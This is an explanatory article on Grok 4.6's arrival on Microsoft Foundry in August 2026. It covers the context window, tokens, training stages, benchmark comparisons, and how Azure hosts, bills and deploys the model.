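# Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry: hosting, context window, price and safeguards

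## What was announced in August 2026

Grok is a family of large language models, which generate text in response to text, and also the name of the chatbot that runs on them. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, develops Grok and released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026. On 26 August, it announced that organizations could also use the model through Microsoft Foundry, the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud where customers choose, test and run AI models. Microsoft opened the model there as a public preview, a release available to every customer before general availability.

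SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the release post of 12 August, described a model for visual and interactive projects and, above all, for long-running agents. An agent is a model that works through many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a code runner and reading the results before it continues. SpaceXAI's examples were researching a topic, working across all the source files of a program, and turning an idea into a finished application. Customers could use Grok 4.6 that day in Grok Build, the company's own coding tool, and in Cursor, another programming tool. SpaceXAI had bought Cursor in June for $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Customers could also use the model through SpaceXAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

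### What each company said about Foundry

In its short announcement of 26 August, *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), SpaceXAI called Grok 4.6 its latest flagship and wrote that it "offers a 500k context window and configurable reasoning efforts", with four settings: low, medium, high and xhigh. The context window is the maximum number of tokens (units of text, often pieces of words) that a model can take into account in one request. Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate working the model produces before it answers. Low settings give quicker replies, while high settings give more thorough treatment of hard requests.

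The rest of SpaceXAI's post describes how an organization can use Foundry to compare Grok with other models, test it on its own work, and run it under its usual security controls. The sentence about the 500k window, however, describes the model and does not mention Azure. Two days later AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced Grok 4.6 for its US government regions in almost identical words, including "500k context window", so this looks like a stock description that SpaceXAI's partners reuse. It is decent evidence of what the model can do but weaker evidence of what any particular host allows. The figure is also probably rounded. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6*, the documentation for Google's version of the service, lists a context length of 524,288 (2^19) tokens.

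Microsoft also published an announcement, which Argon Systems reposted as *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*. Much like SpaceXAI, Microsoft said Grok 4.6 was designed for agents that have to plan, recover from errors, find their way around tools and keep making progress with little supervision. Microsoft cited benchmark results supplied by SpaceXAI and included a table of prices. The repost contains no figure for the context window.

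Microsoft (2026) again omitted Grok 4.6's context window size on 9 September, in a roundup of the summer's changes to Foundry. Its table of new models lists grok-4.6 as a preview released on 26 August, with the description "xAI's latest Grok model in Foundry". The same table lists a one-million-token window for Kimi K3, another new model. Little can be inferred from the omission, since the entries for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 don't give a window size either.

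Microsoft's model catalog page for *grok-4.6* listed a context window of 200,000 tokens on 29 August, so the headline figure of 500,000 may not apply to anyone who uses Grok through Azure.

### SpaceXAI and its changing name

Musk founded the company in 2023 as xAI. According to Fortune (2026), he said he wanted an AI that would be "truth seeking" and have a "rebellious streak". The company presented the first Grok in November 2023. Fortune reported in February 2026 that some countries had recently blocked the chatbot for producing sexualized deepfake images of women. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) judged that such images, together with antisemitic answers, had overshadowed xAI's technical advances.

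SpaceX bought xAI with shares on 2 February 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*, the deal valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, of which SpaceX accounted for $1 trillion. Musk said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company and become "the AI products from SpaceX". The combined company went public on the Nasdaq in June, in what SiliconANGLE called the biggest initial public offering on record. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). The group also owns the social network X, which xAI acquired in 2025.

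Grok 4.6 came out barely five weeks after xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI, and the old name was still in use. Microsoft's catalog page lists the provider as "xAI" at the top and the developer as "SpaceXAI (xAI LLC)" further down. Google Cloud also attributes the model to xAI.

It has since changed its name again. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that on 4 October a user on X asked Musk about the name SpaceXSI, and he replied, "Yes, we will make that change." SI stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump wants people to use instead of "artificial intelligence". By early November the company had put the new name on its news page, including in summaries of older posts (SpaceXSI, 2026). The page now says that SpaceXSI signed an agreement in May, when the company was still called xAI. Someone searching for documents about Grok may need all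 three names. The company was called SpaceXAI at the time of the August 2026 announcements.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6's successor, Grok 4.7, on 21 September. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes a larger base model at the same price. Grok 4.6 had been the company's newest flagship for forty days, and had been on Foundry for less than four weeks of that time.

### Microsoft Foundry and the model catalog

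Most organizations that use a large language model rent access to it rather than run it on their own machines. They rent either from the developer or from a cloud company that hosts models from many developers. Foundry is Microsoft's service for hosting models in this second way. Microsoft used to call it Azure AI Studio and then Azure AI Foundry, and both names still appear in older documentation. Moneypenny (2026) writes in *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry*, a post on Microsoft's blog, that Foundry is meant to help teams move from exploring models to running them in finished products.

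Customers start at the model catalog, where they can browse every model on offer. The catalog held more than 1,900 models in May 2025, when Microsoft added Grok 3, according to The Letter Two's *Microsoft Brings Grok 3, Local AI, and Multi-Agent Tools* (2025). Each model has a page, called its catalog card, where Microsoft lists the model's inputs and outputs, its limits, its status and the uses Microsoft advises against. When a customer deploys a model, Microsoft sets up an address on Azure, called an endpoint, to which the customer's software can send requests. Azure's limits, billing and filters then apply.

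Before Grok 4.6, Microsoft had added Grok 3, Grok 4 and, in April 2026, Grok 4.20 to the Foundry catalog. It advertised Grok 4 with a 128K-token context window. Grok 4.6 reached several other outside platforms before Foundry. SpaceXSI dates its arrival in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to 14 August, on Amazon Bedrock to 19 August and on Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform to 21 August. Microsoft was the third big American cloud provider to offer the model, one week after Amazon.

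Because Grok 4.6 has many hosts, a statement about it may describe the model itself, such as how it was trained, or only one host's service. A host can accept shorter requests than the model could handle, set its own prices, cap how much a customer sends per minute, and put its own filters in front of the model. A limit that SpaceXAI states for its API may therefore not apply on Azure, and vice versa.

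### From tokens to words

Cloud companies measure text in tokens rather than words or pages. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The developer builds this vocabulary once, before training, by taking a large sample of text and including each sequence of characters that appears often enough. A common English word is usually a single token, while a rare word, an unusual surname or a typing error is usually split into several. Punctuation and digits also take up tokens.

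In ordinary English prose, a token is about 0.7 to 0.8 of a word, so 500,000 tokens come to about 350,000 to 400,000 words. Jin (2026), in *Grok 4.6 Илона Маска добрался до Microsoft Foundry*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the same range and describes it as hundreds of pages at once. The table applies the same ratio to the main limits, assuming 500 words per page.

| Limit | Tokens | English words | Pages |
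|---|---|---|---|
| Context window, SpaceXAI's announcement | 500,000 | 350,000 to 400,000 | 700 to 800 |
| Context window, Microsoft's catalog card | 200,000 | 140,000 to 160,000 | 280 to 320 |
| Output limit, Microsoft's catalog card | 128,000 | about 90,000 to 102,000 | 180 to 205 |

The ratio is a rule of thumb for English and doesn't work for computer code, where it is hard to say what a word is. The line `total_price += item.price * quantity;`, for example, has four names and four operators or punctuation marks. The symbols use tokens, the tokenizer may split a compound name like `total_price` into several pieces, and indentation can use tokens too. Counting lines works better for code. If a line averages ten tokens, 500,000 tokens is about 50,000 lines, but that average varies a lot with the language and coding style.

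The number of tokens per word also varies by language. Developers usually build the vocabulary from mostly English text, so English words get most of the whole-word entries and words in other languages break into more tokens. This affects a language like Russian, where one noun takes many endings, more than it affects English. Jin was writing for Russian readers but used the usual English ratio, and a Russian text of 400,000 words would probably not fit in 500,000 tokens. At two tokens per word, a 500,000-token window holds 250,000 words. Counting characters is more useful for Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words. Tokenizers also differ between companies, so the same contract can take more tokens on one company's model than on another's. The only way to be sure a document fits is to count its tokens with the model's own tokenizer.

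Along with the document, the context window has to hold the customer's standing instructions, any images, and the earlier part of the conversation, because the model stores nothing between requests and has to process the history again each time. On many services the answer has to fit in the window too. The output limit is a separate cap on the number of tokens a model may generate in one response. A customer can reach it with plenty of room left in the window, for instance by asking for a translation of a very long book in one go.

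Agents fill a context window faster than people do. Each time an agent opens a file or runs a search, the result is added to the text the model has to process at the next step. If every step adds 5,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after 40 steps and a 500,000-token window after 100. The agent's software then has to drop or summarize earlier steps before the work can continue.

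## How Grok 4.6 was trained and how it performs

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 mainly for long agent runs that fill a context window. The company released it just over a month after Grok 4.5 and describes it as an extension of that model. The release post and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describe the same training stages but give almost no quantities.

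### The stages of training

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token across a huge quantity of text. Developers call the result a base model, and AI companies often reuse one across several releases (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Grok 4.6 probably has the same base model as Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI doesn't say so, but the month between the two releases is very little time to pretrain a new one, and the company advertised a "new, larger base model" only when Grok 4.7 arrived in September. The pretraining data consisted of public material, material that SpaceXAI generated itself, and other data it had the rights to use, with a cutoff of January 2026.

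After pretraining, SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 further on more carefully chosen material, a stage it calls supplemental training. SpaceXAI says this stage was longer than Grok 4.5's but does not give the length of either. The material included engineering data, anonymized records of how people work in Cursor, and model-written text about reasoning and advanced technical concepts. Some of it dates from as late as June 2026. SpaceXAI also improved the optimizer, the procedure that sets how much the model's internal numbers change after each batch of examples.

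The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample requests paired with complete answers. For an agent, the sample answer is a trajectory, which is the record of a whole task, including every tool call, its result and the reasoning in between. SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 write new trajectories covering different reasoning efforts, subjects such as science, software engineering and office work, and several harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it). SpaceXAI then used models to check the trajectories and discarded the problematic ones. Generating trajectories with an older model is cheap, but a new model that only copies Grok 4.5's solutions is unlikely to become much better than Grok 4.5, and it may pick up any mistakes that the checks missed.

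Reinforcement learning, the last stage, can go further because the model works out its own solutions. It attempts a task, a person or an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Grok 4.6 trained on office work, general coding, and special environments for web development, computer-aided design (CAD) and kernel optimization, which means rewriting the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on AI chips so they run faster. Kernel optimization suits reinforcement learning well because a computer can check that the new kernel gives the right output and time it.

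SpaceXAI tested this skill on its own systems by having an earlier version of Grok 4.6 try to speed up the software that runs Grok's chat service. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible changes and proposed seven, three of which now run in the live service. SpaceXAI reports that together they let the service process 3.1% more prompt text and write 1.5% more answer text in the same time. These gains are small, but on a large service even 1% saves a lot of chip time.

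### The size of the model

Microsoft's announcement describes Grok 4.6 as built on SpaceXAI's "1.5T-scale model family", a phrase from SpaceXAI's model card. "1.5T" almost certainly means 1.5 trillion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, but neither company says so. Because the phrase gives the "scale" of a "family", Grok 4.6 itself could be somewhat larger or smaller.

Grok 4.6 seems likely to use a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which only part of the network works on any one token, since the changes that Grok tested on the chat software included some for "fused MoE". If so, its speed and running cost depend largely on how many parameters are active at a time, which even an exact total parameter count would not reveal. SpaceXAI gives no figure for the active parameters, the amount of training data, the computing power, or the share of the data that came from Cursor.

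### What the reasoning settings change

*Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, compares September 2026 results for Grok 4.6 at all four reasoning-effort settings with those of an OpenAI model. The score in the table is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests at that time.

| Model and setting | Index score | Output tokens per task | Reasoning tokens among them | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
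|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, low | 35 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3.3 | $0.48 |
| Grok 4.6, medium | 43 | 28,000 | 14,000 | 8.5 | $1.50 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 44 | 36,000 | 19,000 | 10.1 | $1.86 |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 44 | 38,000 | 20,000 | 11.3 | $2.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 42 | 13,000 | 6,000 | 4.0 | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 44 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5.5 | $1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 47 | 29,000 | 17,000 | 7.5 | $1.99 |

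Going from low to medium adds eight points and triples the cost. Spending more than that gains very little, at least on this mix of tasks. The xhigh setting costs about a quarter more than high for the same rounded score. Some kinds of work can still benefit. In SpaceXAI's model card, Grok 4.6 scores 53.0% on high and 60.0% on xhigh on EEBench, a test of circuit and chip design. On CursorBench, a coding test, the gain is less than one point.

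SpaceXAI also writes in the model card that Grok 4.6 gets results "with fewer steps and fewer output tokens than other frontier models". The evidence for fewer steps is decent. On a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Grok 4.6 took an average of about 53 turns, compared with about 103 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and processed a quarter as much input. The claim about output tokens is true of only some rivals. Grok 4.6 on high wrote less than Claude Sonnet 5, which used 44,000 tokens per task according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. But GPT-5.6 Sol matched Grok's score of 44 with 20,000 tokens to Grok's 36,000, in roughly half the time, and was cheaper per task despite a higher price per token.

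The difference in time comes mostly from how much text each model writes, since their speeds are similar. Grok 4.6 on high produced 59 tokens per second and GPT-5.6 Sol on xhigh produced 60. Artificial Analysis measured Grok on SpaceXAI's own service, so its speed on Azure may differ.

### SpaceXAI's results table

At launch, SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.6 on high with Grok 4.5 and with GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, both on max. It left out Claude Opus 5, which then led all four on the index. The last column below adds Opus 5, with figures from SpaceXAI's model card and, for the index, from Artificial Analysis.

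| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 56 | 61 | 62 | 63 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1753 | 1526 | 1728 | 1741 | 1849 |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1577 | 1313 | 1502 | 1574 | 1715 |
| APEX-Agents | 57.5% | 47.1% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 60.6% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
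| CursorBench 3.2 | 69.9% | 66.7% | 67.2% | 70.5% | — |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.9% | 54% | 73% | 70% | 74% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (extended) | 61.3% | 56.6% | 60.6% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| APEX-SWE | 56.4% | 53.6% | — | 58.8% | 63.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 26% | 15.7% | 34.6% | 34.1% | 43.5% |

Fable 5's FrontierCode score in SpaceXAI's launch table is doubtful. The model card lists 64.9% for Fable 5 and 63.6% for Opus 5, so SpaceXAI may have copied Opus 5's score by mistake.

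In August, the Intelligence Index combined nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists among them GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very hard academic questions, and tests of scientific programming, physics, bank customer service and command-line work. A one-point difference on such a mixture means little, so Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) was fair to describe Grok 4.6 as essentially even with GPT-5.6 Sol. The five-point rise over Grok 4.5 is more impressive, given how little time had passed.

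#### Office and legal work

GDPval-AA asks a model to produce documents, analyses and other things that people in economically important occupations make for a living. Artificial Analysis sets two models' versions of the same task against each other, has them judged for quality, and turns the wins and losses into an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of comparisons equal to

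1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Grok 4.6 leads Grok 4.5 by 227 points, so it would win about 79% of comparisons between the two. It would win about 54% against GPT-5.6 Sol, which it leads by 25 points, and about 52% against Fable 5, which it leads by 12. Artificial Analysis treats Grok 4.6 and Fable 5 as statistically indistinguishable. Opus 5 would beat Grok 4.6 in about 63% of comparisons.

AA-Briefcase uses longer projects that would take a professional several weeks. The agent works through a set of files without internet access and produces spreadsheets, presentations, memos or financial models. Graders combine a checklist with side-by-side judgments of the analysis and the presentation. Grok 4.6 and Fable 5 score about the same here too, at 1577 and 1574. GPT-5.6 Sol is behind at 1502, and Opus 5 is well ahead.

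Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. An agent works across email, chat, documents and spreadsheets, and passes a task only if its result meets every criterion. The Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests legal work on client files, is similarly strict. When Vals AI, an outside testing company, ran the models on it, Grok 4.6 came first with 15.8%. All the models failed most of the test, partly because the grading is so strict.

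#### Coding

DeepSWE measures how many long software engineering tasks an agent completes. Datacurve designed the test so that models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Grok 4.6 scored 65.9%, up from Grok 4.5's 54% but behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 73%. The xhigh setting raises Grok 4.6's score only to 67.0%.

FrontierCode tests whether an open-source project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. Working code can still fail, for example because it doesn't follow the project's style or changes files it shouldn't. The five models in the table have similar scores on this test. APEX-SWE, also from Mercor, covers connecting software systems and diagnosing failures from logs and similar data.

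CursorBench is the least trustworthy of the coding tests for comparing different companies' models. Cursor, which belongs to SpaceX, wrote the tasks and ran the models. SpaceXAI also trained Grok 4.6 on data from people working in Cursor, and the tasks imitate that work. The score may well predict how Grok 4.6 performs inside Cursor, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will perform in another company's tools. According to the model card, outside groups ran the other tests in the table, although Grok 4.6 used SpaceXAI's own Grok Build harness for some of them.

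Grok 4.6 beats Fable 5 only on GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase and the legal test. It beats GPT-5.6 Sol on those three and, more narrowly, on APEX-Agents, CursorBench and FrontierCode. So it does best on office work and worst on the hardest technical tasks.

Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 on two tests. On SpaceXAI's internal test of factual reliability, it made unsupported or invented claims in 1.7% of cases, up from 0.98%. On DeepSearchQA, which asks questions that take several searches to answer, its score fell from 85.3% to 81.6%. SpaceXAI published both results in the model card but not in the launch table.

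### Microsoft's choice of highlights

Argon Systems' repost of Microsoft's announcement lists Terminal-Bench 3.0, 3DCodeBench and AA-Briefcase under the heading "Benchmark highlights". It doesn't include the scores, which are in SpaceXAI's model card.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 tests whether an AI agent can complete hard tasks in software, machine learning, science, security and other fields by typing commands into a computer. Grok 4.6 completed 26% of the tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each completed about 34% and Opus 5 completed 43.5%. This is Grok 4.6's worst result relative to its rivals in SpaceXAI's launch table, which makes it an odd one for Microsoft to cite as evidence of "strong performance" on sustained engineering work. But Grok also improved most on this test in relative terms, by about two thirds over Grok 4.5's 15.7%, so Microsoft's description makes more sense as a statement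 about progress within the Grok family.

Grok 4.6 looks stronger on an older version of the test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Artificial Analysis measured 88.4%, in line with the leading models. By August the best models had solved most of that version, so it could no longer separate them well, while the harder tasks in version 3.0 did.

The model card also includes SWE-Marathon, a test that bears even more directly on Microsoft's claim that Grok 4.6 stays on task over long-running work. Its engineering jobs can take several hours and millions of tokens. Grok 4.6 completed 31.9% of them, barely more than Grok 4.5's 29.4%. Opus 5 completed 50.0%, Fable 5 45.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.5%. SpaceXAI left this result out of its launch table, and Microsoft doesn't mention it either.

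Grok 4.6 did much better on 3DCodeBench, in which an agent writes a program that builds a three-dimensional object ready for use in other software. The program must run and produce the right shape. Grok 4.6 scored 54.0%, ahead of Opus 5 at 49.9%, Grok 4.5 at 49.8% and Fable 5 at 43.7%. However, SpaceXAI credits no outside evaluator for these scores and lists no score for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Microsoft sees the model's 3DCodeBench result as a sign of its potential in manufacturing, robotics and product design. Related tests in the model card support this only in part. Grok 4.6 leads on CADGenBench, which tests generating CAD models from written prompts, with 40.9% against 37.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On PartBench, a test of mechanical part design, it is just behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 leads on EEBench and on CADBench, another design test. An engineering company could reasonably shortlist Grok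 4.6, but would have to test it on its own designs.

AA-Briefcase is the safest of Microsoft's choices, because Artificial Analysis ran it and Grok 4.6 was among the best models of the time.

### Where Grok 4.6 stands in December 2026

Grok 4.6's score on the Intelligence Index had fallen from 61 to 31 by 1 December because Artificial Analysis kept replacing the index's tests with harder ones, not because the model got worse. Scores from different versions of the index are therefore not comparable. For example, SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line test in the August index, and 20.3% on its later replacement, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

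But harder tests are only part of the explanation, because they lowered Grok 4.6's score more than those of its old rivals. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of the index in September, Fable 5 and Opus 5 each lost 12 points, falling from 62 to 50 and from 63 to 51. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 14 points and Grok 4.6 lost 17. Grok 4.6's tie with GPT-5.6 Sol at launch therefore depended partly on which tests the index included. For instance, the August version still included the banking test, where Grok 4.6 had one of the two best scores.

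The newest version of the index is even less favorable to Grok 4.6. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GDPval-AA, one of the tests on which Grok 4.6 did best, and gave science and coding a quarter of the weight each. Most of the index now uses private questions or held-out answers, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the tests, deliberately or by accident.

Grok 4.6 has also fallen further behind newer models. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked SpaceXAI fourth among AI developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The leading models were then Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which have both since had successors. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5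 at 59. Even on the xhigh setting, Grok 4.6 scores 31, about half as much as these models and well below the median of 44 for the models that Artificial Analysis considers comparable.

Grok 4.6 is no longer especially quick or concise for its class. On the xhigh setting, Artificial Analysis measured 12.8 minutes per task against a median of 11.7, and 79.9 million output tokens for the whole index against a median of 65.8 million. Its output speed on SpaceXAI's own service has risen from 55 to 76 tokens per second since September.

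Axios reported that Musk predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". In SpaceXAI's comparison, Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on every test and nearly doubled its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, reaching 38.0%. On DeepSWE it scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol, and on a test of clinical reasoning it was further behind. Sol was already on sale when Musk made his prediction. Artificial Analysis now marks Grok 4.6 as deprecated and suggests considering Grok 4.7 instead, but this does not mean that Microsoft has withdrawn Grok 4.6 from Foundry.

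## How Microsoft hosts and sells Grok

Grok 4.6 was the sixth numbered version of Grok that Microsoft added to its catalog in fifteen months. Microsoft has published few details about how it runs Grok 4.6, so the earlier versions and Foundry's general rules are the best guide to the service customers get.

### Grok on Azure since 2025

Microsoft began offering Grok models on 19 May 2025, with Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 Mini. Both were free until early June, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025), and priced by the token after that. Neowin's *Microsoft brings xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini models* reported that Microsoft hosted the models and billed for them itself. Microsoft has done the same with later versions.

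Microsoft took longer to release Grok 4, opening it to everyone in late September 2025, more than two months after xAI's own release. *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* (Tom's Hardware) reports that selected customers first had access through a private preview. Two cheaper models, announced together in *Announcing the Grok 4 Fast Models from xAI* (Moneypenny, 2025), had arrived a few days before the full release. One works through a problem before answering, and the other answers immediately.

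Microsoft added Grok models more quickly in 2026. Grok 4 became generally available on 27 February, according to *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026). The first Grok 4.1 Fast model entered preview the same day and the second on 4 March. Grok 4.20 followed in April and Grok 4.3 in May. The table combines these dates with Microsoft's retirement schedule as it appeared online on 9 June.

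| Model | Reached Foundry | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini | 19 May 2025 | Retired 1 May 2026 |
| Grok 4 Fast (two models) | September 2025 | Retired 1 May 2026 |
| Grok 4 | September 2025 | Generally available |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (two models) | 27 February and 4 March 2026 | Generally available |
| Grok 4.20 (two models) | 8 April 2026 | Preview, to retire 6 April 2027 |
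| Grok 4.3 | May 2026 | Preview |
| Grok 4.6 | 26 August 2026 | Preview |

Grok 4.5 is missing from the table because Microsoft seems never to have offered it on Foundry. SpaceXAI trained it jointly with Cursor and released it on 8 July as a model for coding and office work, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). There is no sign that Microsoft announced it or gave it a catalog card. Azure customers apparently went straight from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.6, so the change for them is larger than the improvements over Grok 4.5 that SpaceXAI advertised.

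Models also leave the catalog quickly. Grok 3 lasted just under a year and the Grok 4 Fast models about seven months. A company that builds a product on one version will probably have to test a replacement, and perhaps rewrite its instructions to the model, roughly once a year.

### What each company gains

In its Grok 3 announcement, Microsoft wrote that it wanted to support a variety of models "rather than relying on a single model provider". It didn't name the provider, but OpenAI's models had been the main attraction of Azure's AI services until then. A large catalog also protects Microsoft's income, because a customer who switches from GPT to Grok inside Foundry still pays Microsoft.

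Selling Grok through Azure gives SpaceXAI access to companies that already have an Azure contract. A large company can take months to put a new supplier through legal and security review, and buying Grok through Azure avoids much of that. SpaceXAI advertises Microsoft's security controls and a single bill in its guide for Azure customers. Microsoft also hosts the model, so SpaceXAI doesn't have to use its own computers to answer these customers' requests.

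In return, SpaceXAI gives up access to customers' data. It trained Grok 4.6 partly on anonymized records from Cursor, but Microsoft's terms don't allow it to collect similar data from Foundry. Neither announcement covers how the companies divide the revenue.

### What "Direct from Azure" means

The Foundry catalog contains models that Microsoft sells itself and models that other companies sell through the catalog. Microsoft labels the models it sells itself "Direct from Azure", though some documents call them "Azure Direct Models" or "models sold directly by Azure". The catalog card for Grok 4.6 has the "Direct from Azure" label.

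For these models, Microsoft bills the customer's Azure subscription, provides support and applies Azure's service-level agreements, which are contractual promises about things like how often a service will be available. The customer doesn't sign a separate contract with SpaceXAI. Microsoft's model-specific terms make the Grok license part of the customer's existing Foundry agreement.

SpaceXAI does keep the right to enforce xAI's acceptable use policy. The same terms bind Grok users to that policy and name xAI as a "third-party beneficiary", meaning that it can enforce the policy even though it isn't a party to the contract. Customers therefore have to follow both Microsoft's rules and the developer's. However, SpaceXAI probably wouldn't discover most violations on its own, because it can't see what Foundry customers send to the model. It would have to learn of them from Microsoft, a complaint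 or something the customer published.

Anthropic's Claude models are a useful comparison because they are in the same catalog. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *What customer data is retained by Anthropic when using Claude Models*, Meyer (2026) summarizes the arrangement from Microsoft's documentation as it stood in April.

| | Grok 4.6 | Claude, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Microsoft, on Azure | Anthropic, on infrastructure it manages |
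| Who processes the prompts | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Who handles sign-in and billing | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Main terms | The customer's Foundry agreement, plus xAI's acceptable use policy | Anthropic's terms of use |

A lawyer checking where confidential documents go would have to examine a different company's promises for each model, even though developers deploy both from one website and pay for both on one bill.

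Customers can run some catalog models through a third arrangement, managed compute. According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, Azure copies the model onto virtual machines that are reserved for the customer and that the customer manages. This mostly suits open models, whose developers let others run copies. Microsoft has not announced managed compute for Grok 4.6.

### One request from start to finish

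xAI's *Microsoft Foundry*, a setup guide last updated in June 2026, covers the whole process of using Grok on Azure. It was written for Grok 4.3, but the steps should be much the same for Grok 4.6, which Microsoft sells in the same way. Suppose a manufacturer wants its purchasing software to send supplier contracts to Grok 4.6 and get back a list of unusual clauses.

Someone at the company first creates a Foundry resource and then a project inside it. Azure attaches billing, security and network settings to the resource, while the project holds the deployed models and lets colleagues work on them together. Creating a resource requires permission, usually through Azure's Contributor role, which an IT department may not want to grant freely.

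The employee then finds Grok 4.6 in the catalog, picks a deployment type and names the deployment. The name can't be changed later, and the software has to include it in every request. If the deployment is named `contract-check` but the software requests `grok-4.6`, Azure returns a 404 ("not found") error even though the model is running. If the deployment gets stuck before it is ready, xAI suggests checking the quota for the region and Azure's notifications, then trying again.

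Next, the software has to authenticate. xAI recommends Microsoft Entra ID, the identity service that many companies already use for employee logins. Entra ID issues a temporary credential, and Azure checks whether the account behind it has a role that allows it to call models. Deploying models requires a different role, so a developer who has just set up Grok can still get a 401 "unauthorized" error on the first request. Some resources also accept an API key, a long password that works for anyone who has a copy. A key is quicker to set up but riskier if it leaks.

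The software can now send the contract to the project's endpoint. Foundry accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so developers can keep using OpenAI's libraries and change little more than the address, the credential and the model name. The request contains the contract and the instructions. Developers can also include a limit on the answer's length and a description of any tools the model may use. Azure can refuse the request if the company has used up its quota for that minute or if the contract doesn't fit in the context window.

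Azure's content filter checks the prompt and the answer for harmful material and can block either. Supplier contracts are unlikely to trigger the filter, but some ordinary documents from a hospital or a police force might. xAI advises reviewing the filter's settings and the standing instructions to the model.

If the request succeeds, the answer comes back all at once or bit by bit as the model writes it. If the company has given Grok tools, the response may instead be a request to use one, for example to look up a supplier in a database. The company's software runs the lookup and sends the result back in a new request, which goes through the same checks. An agent may repeat this dozens of times before it finishes a task. Tool use can fail if a tool's description doesn't match the inputs it needs, or if the software expects several tool calls at once and the deployment doesn't support that.

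Finally, Azure bills the company for the tokens and records token use, response times and errors for the deployment. Each response includes a request identifier, which the software should save because anyone who asks for help will need it, along with the deployment name and the approximate time. Slow answers are harder to diagnose than errors, since the cause may be the network connection to Azure or heavy demand for the model. Reserving capacity helps only if the cause is heavy demand.

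A company moving from SpaceXAI's own API to Foundry can keep most of its prompts and tool descriptions, but xAI warns that some of the newest experimental features may not work there.

### Deployment types

The deployment type determines where Azure may process a request and how the customer pays. Argon Systems' repost of Microsoft's announcement lists only the Global Standard type for Grok 4.6.

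| Type | Where Azure may process requests | Payment | Offered for Grok 4.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Standard | Any part of the world where Azure runs the model | Per token | Yes |
| Data Zone Standard | Within the United States or within the European Union | Per token | Not announced |
| Provisioned throughput | Depends on the version the customer buys | For reserved capacity | Unclear |

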